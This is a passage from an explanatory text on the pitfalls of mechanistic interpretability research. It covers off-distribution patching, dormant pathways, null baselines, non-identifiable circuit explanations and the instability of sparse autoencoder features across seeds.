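An intervention can also create a situation that almost never arises in practice. Suppose the clinic that measures salt with both a food diary and a urine test uses a formula whose salt term is 5 × diary − 4 × test. For a patient who eats 10 grams, both measurements are 10 and the term is 10. If the patient cuts down to 5 grams, both measurements fall to 5 and so does the term. But if we change only the diary to 5, the term becomes 25 − 40 = −15. That is the formula's correct output for a patient whose diary shows half as much salt as the urine test, but the training data contained hardly anyone like that.

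Ablating part of a network can have the same problem. Kadem and Zheng note that replacing a head's output with its average is less likely to produce unusual activations than replacing it with zeros. The choice of ablation method can also change the conclusion. According to *Case Studies*, a web page that grades published claims about mechanisms, Miller and colleagues later found that the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness score drops from 87% under mean ablation to below 50% under other kinds. Such a score is hard to interpret unless the researchers report how they ablated the rest of the model.

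Using activations from real runs only partly solves the problem, because a patch combines values from one run with values from another, and that combination may never occur in an unpatched run.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

The risk is greater when researchers patch only one direction of an activation. They often find the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction whose patch gives the desired output. If v is a direction of length 1, h the activation in the current run and h′ the activation in the other run, the patch is

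h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The network copies its input x to its output through the third unit. The first unit also carries x, but it is causally disconnected because it does not feed into the output. The second unit is dormant, because it could change the output but is always 0.

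Suppose x is 1 in the current run and 5 in the other. Patching the third unit changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5) and gives the correct output, 5. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0), gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is also correct, although neither of those units normally affects the output. The patch uses the difference in the first unit to activate the second, producing hidden values that no real input produces.

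Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find one direction for name order in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the MLP neurons of layer 8, which the earlier circuit study had found unimportant for this task. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. The patches are meant to make the model prefer the wrong name, which it does on average when the figure is above 100%.

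| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on the output. The learned MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part in those dimensions, and patching the whole MLP activation didn't work at all. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual-stream direction represents name order, while the MLP direction works mainly through a dormant pathway.

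*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the test can reject good explanations. In the three-unit network, even the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which produces only 20% of the original effect.

That 20% depends on the remainder being shorter than 1. When Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to length 1, the patch has its full effect. But patching along the rescaled remainder of the misleading direction also has its full effect, since only one direction in this small network influences the output, so the test can't separate good directions from bad ones here. They acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their example, because rotating the hidden units can swap the two directions. They argue that in a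 real transformer such a rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the measurements. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share the work, so one that removes nearly half the preference is significant even if it rarely changes the answer. Both groups doubt that this MLP layer represents name order, but they disagree about whether a partial effect of 46.7% would have misled anyone.

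### When a part does more than the whole

In the residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. This is common. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that on CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median score for DAS is two to three times the median for patching the whole state. A larger effect does not by itself show that DAS has isolated the concept from everything that interferes with it.

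Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. If patching the whole state moves the answer by 4 and patching a learned direction moves it by 12, patching the rest of the state must move it back by about 8. The learned direction may have a larger effect simply because it leaves out the parts that work against it, not because it represents the concept more cleanly than other directions.

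The usual training goal for DAS rewards ever larger effects, so it favours such directions. In the film review example, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input. Across fourteen models, this brought the effect just before the output close to the correct size. A direction whose effect is too large may still be right, but the excess isn't extra evidence for it.

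### Comparing with a network that learned nothing

A result needs a comparison that shows what would have happened without the supposed mechanism. Méloux and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of a BERT language model with random weights to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews. The probe beat chance, although the network had learned nothing. Suppose a probe scores 85% on a trained network and 65% on a random one, and guessing would score 50%. Then only 20 of the 35 points above chance are evidence that training made sentiment easier to read from the activations.

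Researchers can choose among several such null comparisons, depending on the question:

- Random weights throughout the network test whether the finding depends on training.
- Random weights in one block test whether it depends on what that block learned.
- Shuffled labels test whether the analysis can find a pattern where there is none.
- Partly trained copies of the model help to show when the pattern appeared.

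Random directions are a much weaker comparison for a direction found by a search. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that 5,120 perpendicular directions share the effect of the whole state, so a random one has on average about 1/5,120 of it, and almost any search will find a direction with a larger effect. It is fairer to repeat the search where the mechanism is missing. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. Finding an effective direction in the original MLP is therefore poor evidence that the MLP had learned anything about name order.

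### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Even a well-controlled experiment supports only some kinds of claim. Joshi and colleagues use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each level needs stronger evidence than the one before. They apply it to a model that refuses harmful requests:

1. *Association*: some activations predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal is decodable, but not that the model uses those activations to refuse.
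2. *Intervention*: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts. This doesn't show that they are the only mechanism, or that the change will work against new attacks.
3. *Counterfactual*: on a particular prompt where the model gave in, a certain change to its activations would have made it refuse.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for a specific edit to a specific prompt. Researchers can run the same prompt with and without the edit, whereas they can't observe the same patient both taking and not taking a drug. They still have to state what they hold fixed, for example whether later layers are allowed to compensate, and the answer may be different for another prompt.

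At the second level, the fourth condition of a controlled experiment also often fails. An average over the tested prompts may not hold for others, and Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question. Makelov and colleagues guarded against this by testing their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. But in a separate experiment on facts, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that it would probably not work for any other pair.

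In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They judged the strength of a claim partly from verbs such as "encodes", so some of these claims may reflect loose wording rather than mistaken beliefs.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that authors disclose their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experimental result supports a causal conclusion. Authors would say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

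Lin and Liu would list three assumptions for the indirect-object circuit: the circuit includes every pathway for the task, patching doesn't activate other pathways, and the difference between the two names' scores is a good measure of the behaviour. The original study's completeness test had already shown that the first assumption is at least partly false.

None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined had a section on identification assumptions. Their larger audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. The case for disclosing these assumptions rests mainly on the argument that a causal claim is unclear without them.

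### When any network matches any algorithm

Researchers often want to show that a network implements a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction formalizes this claim by requiring a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable and changing the corresponding activations have matching effects. To test this, researchers replace one of the algorithm's variables with its value from another input, make the corresponding patch in the network, and measure the percentage of cases in which the two outputs agree, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

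The mapping can perform some of the algorithm's computation. Suppose a program computes (x − y)(x + y) from the intermediate values p = x − y and q = x + y, and we falsely explain it as squaring x and y and subtracting the results. The mapping can recover x as (p + q)/2 and y as (q − p)/2, then square them to get the algorithm's variables, x² and y².

For x = 5 and y = 3, p is 2 and q is 8. To replace x² with its value from an input where x = 7, we change (p + q)/2 from 5 to 7 and keep (q − p)/2 at 3. This makes p = 4 and q = 10, and the program returns 40. The algorithm also gives 49 − 9 = 40. The explanation will pass every test of this kind, even though the squaring happens only in the mapping and not in the program.

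*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a far more general result. If the mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof also requires that the possible inputs be countable, as texts are, and that the network have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Every layer must give different inputs different activations, and every output must be reachable from every layer.

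Roughly, the proof works because an activation that is unique to one input identifies that input. A flexible enough mapping can then match that activation to the value of every variable in the algorithm. When someone changes a variable, the mapping can supply an activation that produces the required output.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. A nonlinear mapping matched an algorithm for the indirect-object task with 100% accuracy to language models with random weights, even though these models can't do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In another task, the accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50% with every mapping they tried, apparently because even the nonlinear ones were not flexible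 enough.

The usual safeguard is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues' proof then no longer applies, but some ambiguity remains because (p + q)/2 and (q − p)/2 are also linear. The restriction also assumes that networks represent variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks with nonlinear representations, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly.

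### Finding a fact and changing it

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, that should also be the best place to change it. Researchers have used patching to locate facts in GPT models, and a method called ROME to edit them. ROME changes the output matrix W of one MLP layer:

W′ = W + a bᵀ

The vector b responds to the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and a pushes the output towards a new answer, such as "Rome" instead of "Paris". Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that such edits also work in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. Locating a fact therefore did not reliably show where an edit would succeed.

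The three-unit network suggests why. Its first unit carries the input but has an output weight of 0. Changing that weight to 1 doubles the output, even though the unit contributed nothing before. Similarly, an edit only needs to connect the new answer to a signal that identifies the subject.

Makelov and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in GPT-2 XL. In a range of middle layers, they could closely imitate ROME's edits by changing activations along a single direction. They scored each intervention from 0, for no change, to 1, for complete certainty of the new answer. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every score fell below 0.001. The imitations therefore depended on a signal that normally doesn't pass through the MLP's output matrix, and ROME's edits probably depend on it too.

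A successful edit is not evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. This may not matter to an engineer who only wants a different answer, but Makelov and colleagues also cite studies in which edits failed to carry over to related facts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still give directions to it from the Louvre in Paris.

### What better experiments cost

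To test for compensation, researchers have to remove parts in combination. The attention heads of K2-Horizon's 32B model form about 8.4 million pairs, so researchers can test only selected groups. Repeating an ablation by replacing the removed values with zeros, averages and values from other inputs is more manageable, but it at least triples the number of runs.

Comparing a learned direction with the whole state takes only one more patched run per prompt pair and no training. Checking for a disconnected part is easy in an MLP, where the output matrix determines which directions have no effect, but harder in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found no direction there that was disconnected from all later components, so they counted a direction as disconnected if the three name mover heads didn't read it. They could do this only because an earlier study had worked out the circuit.

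Null comparisons can also take little compute. Méloux and colleagues note that shuffling labels or resetting one block takes at most about one extra run of the model. If a real result beats 20 random versions, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. When the analysis itself involves training, as with a DAS search or a sparse autoencoder, repeating it on 20 random networks takes about 20 times as much compute as doing it once.

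Writing new prompts that vary one factor at a time takes human effort, and for some properties such prompts may not exist. Restricting the mapping to linear functions requires no extra computing power, but it could hide a real nonlinear mechanism. Disclosing assumptions takes only a page or so, though Lin and Liu accept that such sections could turn into boilerplate. Méloux and colleagues would not ask for all these steps in exploratory work, where a quick patch can suggest a hypothesis to test later.

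## Whether a network has one correct explanation

Several explanations can fit the results of even a well-controlled experiment. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to explanations. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity.

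### Duplicate columns and reordered neurons

A linear regression is identifiable as long as no input is an exact combination of the others. Now suppose the salt column appears in the clinic's database twice by mistake. The salt term of the blood pressure formula becomes

a × salt + b × salt, where a + b = 1.0

and every such pair of weights gives the same predictions. In general, let X be the data, with one row per patient and one column per input, so that weights w give the predictions Xw. If Xv = 0 for some vector v that isn't zero, then X(w + tv) = Xw for any number t, so there are infinitely many solutions. Here v has a 1 for one salt column, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere.

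More data can't determine the separate weights of two inputs that are exact copies, though it can if the inputs only nearly agree. The data still determine the sum a + b, which is the effect of a gram of salt. Adding a rule for choosing the weights doesn't always give a single answer. Preferring small squared weights gives (0.5, 0.5), but preferring as few non-zero weights as possible leaves a tie between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

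Networks have exact symmetries of their own. If we swap two neurons in an MLP layer, together with the weights into and out of them, the layer adds up the same terms in a different order. The 26,624 neurons in one layer of K2-Horizon's 32B model have so many possible orders that the number has more than 106,000 digits. We can also rescale matched weights. For a neuron that computes max(0, x) and any positive number c,

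(1/c) × max(0, c × x) = max(0, x)

so doubling the weights into the neuron and halving the weights out of it changes nothing. K2-Horizon's neurons multiply two weighted sums, and the same trick works on the sum that skips the nonlinear function.

Reordering or rescaling neurons, like rotating the residual stream, doesn't change the network's function on any input, and any explanation still holds once we update its labels, for instance from "neuron 7" to "neuron 12". Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Both explanations describe the same fixed network, whereas a Rashomon set contains different models.

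### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to try every circuit. They followed two strategies that researchers also use on large models.

The circuit-first strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. Of all the subnetworks that connect the inputs to the output, 85 computed XOR perfectly when run on their own. An interpretation of one of these circuits reads each neuron as a logic gate, using a threshold to divide its activations into 0 and 1, and is valid if every gate is consistent with its inputs. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, 45,543 in total.

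The algorithm-first strategy is to start with a formula and look for it in the network. There are 56 ways to write XOR in up to three levels of AND, OR and NOT, excluding trivial variants. Researchers tested two of them by looking for ways to match each formula's intermediate values to neurons, and checked each match with interchange interventions. Both formulas fitted the network, with a combined 159 perfectly accurate matches.

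Many of the circuit-first readings exist because a neuron can have more than two activation levels. Suppose a neuron computes 2 − A − B. Its value is 2 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 0 when both are 1. With a threshold of 1.5, it is a NOR gate, which is on only when both inputs are 0. With a threshold of 0.5, it is a NAND gate, which is off only when both inputs are 1. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in a second XOR network. Half treat one first-layer neuron as NAND and another as NOR, and the other half swap the two.

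Some of the multiplicity is only relabelling. In the second network, the algorithm-first search found 12 placements of four formulas. Two of the formulas are

NOT(A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT((A AND B) OR NOT(A OR B))

These are the same formula by De Morgan's laws, and they use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. The other two formulas pair up in the same way, which leaves six placements that still conflict. For example, A OR B in the shorter formula can be placed in either of two neurons.

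The counts grew quickly with size when the researchers trained more networks on simple logic gates:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median readings, circuit first | Median placements, algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The circuit-first figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on more gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, but several still remained. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

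Larger networks cannot be searched exhaustively, but a partial search can still find more than one valid explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 128 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Different circuits in language models

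Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. They used gradient descent to find a small set of edges that does the task with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Both always preferred the correct name, and removing either one reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, near the 50% expected from guessing. Faithfulness, completeness and sparsity were therefore not enough to single out one circuit. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

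Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many competing mechanisms. But their search chooses whether to include each of more than 30,000 edges, and it may sometimes assemble a working circuit that plays no separate role in the intact model. Two circuits that share few edges can also carry out the same steps.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a study from June 2026, tested that second possibility in five open Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt in the copying task contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. The researchers made one version of the task for each of four word-frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed version. They matched the bands for word length and capitalisation. They then ran ACDC to find a circuit three times per version and model,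 on fresh examples each time, which produced 75 circuits.

In the largest model, most of the difference between the seemingly specialised circuits came from repeating the search. Two circuits from the same band shared on average 38% of the edges that appeared in either, barely more than the 37% shared by two circuits from different bands.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five versions and added the edges that ACDC had selected for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy on that band by 76 percentage points and on the other bands by 73. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the original band. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five versions recovered at least 99% of what the common edges alone had missed. Copying the residual stream between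 prompts from different bands worked as well as copying it within a band.

A method that never detects real differences would give the same results, so the researchers ran a positive control. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used attention for one of these rules and MLPs for the other. In these models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, edges again transferred between bands.

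The circuits are only partly interchangeable. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the rarer bands were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits from the common bands were only 72% accurate on rare ones, perhaps because the common-band circuits were smaller. The study also treats each edge as a unit, so it could miss differences between token positions or between features inside a component. It shows that the search is unstable and that several small circuits can perform the task, but not that the intact model runs several independent pathways. Establishing that would require removing several circuits together.

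### Neuron groups and the model's confidence

In a demonstration from Cammarata's essay on readable neurons, Qwen3-32B answers a two-step question about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons changes its answer to "Simba", the intermediate step. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons could produce it.

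The experiments used three smaller models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about who the main character is. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. Replacing all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing random groups never did. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subsets that worked had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model.

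In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more frequent when the model was less confident, as measured by the gap between the scores for the correct and the intermediate answer:

| Gap before the intervention | Cases with separate subsets that work |
|---|---|
| Below 4 | 13 of 15 |
| 4 or more | 4 of 13 |

A gap of 4 makes the correct answer about 55 times as probable as the intermediate one. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, and the confident cases involve different questions from the rest, so the pattern needs a fresh test. Simple arithmetic would produce a similar pattern. If each of 12 neurons closes the gap by 1, any three can overcome a gap of 2.5, so the 12 can form four separate groups. A gap of 7.5 takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. A group can therefore look unique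 just because the gap is large. Yavuz also looked for alternatives only among the 12 selected neurons, so the confident cases may have alternatives that use other neurons.

The groups transferred well to new wordings of the same question, and the 4,096 subsets kept almost the same ranking. On other two-step questions, the groups closed only 9–18% of the gap, compared with 150–190% on their own questions. But transfer alone doesn't show that neurons carry relevant content. In another experiment, setting 12 neurons to zero lowered a model's confidence about capital cities by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions. Replacing their activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations hardly varied between questions, so the neurons probably supplied a constant signal that the model needed for any country.

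### Raising the standard

If too many explanations pass, researchers can make the test stricter, for example by preferring the sparsest circuit. That doesn't single out one explanation in the XOR case, because the 24 listed readings all belong to the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. This would resolve the ambiguity about the neuron that computes 2 − A − B. The neuron has three output levels, and NOR and NAND both fail because each merges two of them. "The number of inputs that are off" covers all three.

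Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a similar standard when they ask that an explanation's intermediate steps match the model's. They hold that a network has one idealised explanation, which consists of its own internal computations. If the match had to be exact, however, only a full description of the network would qualify, and that is no easier to understand than the network. They accept that the right precision depends on what the reader wants to do, but any standard looser than an exact match may again allow several explanations.

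### Describing the whole class

Researchers can report what all the valid explanations have in common instead of choosing one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend looking for what stays the same across conditions and implementations, since an algorithm may be stable even when the components that carry it out change.

This works well for the 24 XOR readings. In each, one first-layer neuron detects whether both inputs are on, another detects whether neither is, and at least one second-layer neuron combines the two into XOR or its opposite. But the network has 58 other valid circuits, with 114,230 readings in total, and a summary of them all might be too vague to be useful.

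Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test for equivalence, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether one model's activations resemble the other's as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. A score near 1 means the test doesn't distinguish the models.

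They tried the test on transformers built to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, using four algorithms based on sorting and two based on counting. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting model averaged 0.01. So the test can group models before anyone has worked out their algorithms. But it requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and in the first XOR network that depends on which of the 85 circuits we start with.

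### Accepting several explanations

Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Researchers could likewise accept several explanations of a network if those explanations predict the same results for every intervention of interest.

This rule rejects some readings of the XOR network that fit all ordinary inputs. In one of the 24 readings, the output is the opposite of the first neuron in the second layer, and the second neuron in that layer has no effect. In another, the output copies the second neuron, and the first has no effect. Both readings fit all ordinary inputs because the two neurons always change together on those inputs. If we change only the first neuron, one reading predicts a different output and the other predicts no change, so at least one of them must fail. Both fail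 if the output depends on both neurons.

The algorithm-first placements have passed interchange tests, but each only on its own neurons. Two placements that put A OR B in different neurons can both correctly predict what happens when their own neuron is swapped. If we accept both, we can't claim that either neuron is the only place where the network represents A OR B. We should also check what each placement predicts when we change the other's neuron, or both neurons together.

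A network with six hidden neurons is small enough that researchers can run all these combinations. Nobody can do that for a language model, so two explanations whose predictions have matched for every intervention so far may differ on the next one. Researchers who accept both need to state which interventions they tried and on which prompts.

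## Sensitivity to data, seeds and hyperparameters

An interpretability result usually describes one trained model, analysed with one set of prompts and settings. If researchers retrain the model, the new network may work differently, so two different explanations can both be correct. But if the explanation changes when they keep the same model and change only the analysis, for example by using other prompts or another random seed, then the explanation depends partly on the analysis.

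### Error bars for a regression

Statisticians have standard ways to measure both kinds of sensitivity in a regression, where the coefficients are the model and its explanation. Suppose the salt coefficient of 1.0 in the blood pressure formula has a standard error of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.6 to 1.4, so the data support a positive coefficient but leave its size uncertain.

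Bootstrapping gives a similar answer without a formula. We draw as many patients as the dataset contains, putting each one back before the next draw, so some patients appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. We refit the model on each of 1,000 such samples and measure how much the coefficient varies.

If the fitting method also chooses which variables to keep, we can count how often it keeps each one. Say the clinic measures salt with both a food diary and a urine test, and the method keeps the diary in 540 samples and the urine test in the other 460. The finding that salt intake predicts blood pressure is then stable, but the choice of the diary over the urine test is not. An analyst who fitted the model only once would not see this. The first question of a decision tree can also change from sample to sample.

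Doing this for a large transformer would require training it hundreds of times. Researchers have retrained very small networks hundreds of times, and small language models a few times. For larger models, they usually keep the network fixed and resample the prompts.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks much like the one that adds on a clock, but these added numbers from 0 to 58 and gave the remainder after division by 59. Some learned the same clock method, while others learned a different one that the researchers named the pizza.

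Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The clock method adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies towards 1. The midpoint of 11 and 3 also lies towards 1, but closer to the centre, and the midpoint of 5 and 9 lies on the opposite side, towards 7. All three pairs add up to 2 o'clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. It can treat the two ends of a line alike by using absolute values, which neurons can easily compute because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

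For a circle with frequency w, the two methods give a possible answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is close to 0 when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 4 and 10, but the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 2. The networks get around this by using several circles with different frequencies.

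Zhong and colleagues compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention gave every token the same weight. In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores for each main circle, while the clock formula explained only about 75%. In the ordinary-attention network, the correct answer's score depended much less on a − b, as the clock formula predicts.

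Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between these two extremes. Networks with weak attention tended to learn the pizza method and networks with strong attention the clock method, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to the clock. They suggest that this is because attention can multiply, while the other layers are better at absolute values and become more capable as the network gets wider. All the networks in this comparison were 100% accurate on the validation data, so accuracy could not be used to tell which method a network had learned.

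Developers of language models don't turn attention down like this, so we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary models differ. The experiment may also understate the variety. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on clean circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the analysis of most of these networks' algorithms for later work.

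### Fifty language models

Nobody can yet sort whole language models by algorithm in this way, but researchers can compare their answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same texts and hyperparameters, but the seed changed the starting weights and how the texts were shuffled into batches.

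Runs of the same size generally had similar accuracy. To measure whether they also gave the same answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Small models give their top answers nearly equal scores on many questions, so a tiny difference in scores can change the top answer. Disagreement is therefore only weak evidence that the models use different algorithms.

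Other results were more consistent. Probes for grammar, topic and other linguistic properties improved fastest between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of the 143,000 training steps, whatever the seed or size. Training was generally stable, but two of the ten largest models had a sudden jump in training error and unusually low final accuracy. A researcher who had trained only one of these two could not have known that it was unusual.

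### One neuron, different texts

The description of a neuron can depend on which texts researchers examine, even when the model stays the same. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons. The sentences from one dataset could suggest a different simple concept for a neuron than those from another dataset. They attributed this partly to each dataset covering only a narrow range of possible sentences.

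For example, Cammarata's *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to steam engines, so someone who tested it only on engineering manuals might label it "steam engines". The label would fit every example they had seen but leave out what activates the neuron most.

Recent studies use much larger collections of text, which makes this mistake less likely for common topics. The risk remains for unusual prompts.

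### SAE features across seeds

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add another source of variation, because researchers have to train them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed.

The researchers paired each of the 32,768 features in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They did this once for the directions that features read and once for the directions that they write. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45°. Only 42% of the features were shared. For larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the share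 was 30%.

Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a researcher using a different seed could have missed it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more stability when they trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on a layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. About 52% of the features appeared in almost every run and about 10% in almost none. The percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the features' decoder directions.

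Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many unstable features responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

Different runs may also represent the same information with different features. The unstable features of different SAEs lay in similar subspaces, even though their directions differed. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, and placed 20 of those features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe a plane, and the seed affects which set an SAE learns. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

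SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few features that were stable across seeds, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Comparing seeds therefore revealed a problem that the description scores did not.

The type of SAE also matters. On GPT-2, SAEs that penalize the total strength of feature activations had almost no unstable features, but in one test they explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of active features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, got the opposite ranking on artificial data, where TopK SAEs recovered the true features much better. However, they set the number of active features to the true number, which is unknown for a language model.

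Song and colleagues also report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a real language model, and argue that researchers have been too pessimistic. Their measure is the average similarity of matched features, so it can be high even when many features fail a strict test. If half the features match perfectly and the other half have a similarity of 0.6, the average is 0.8, but only half count as shared under the 0.7 standard.

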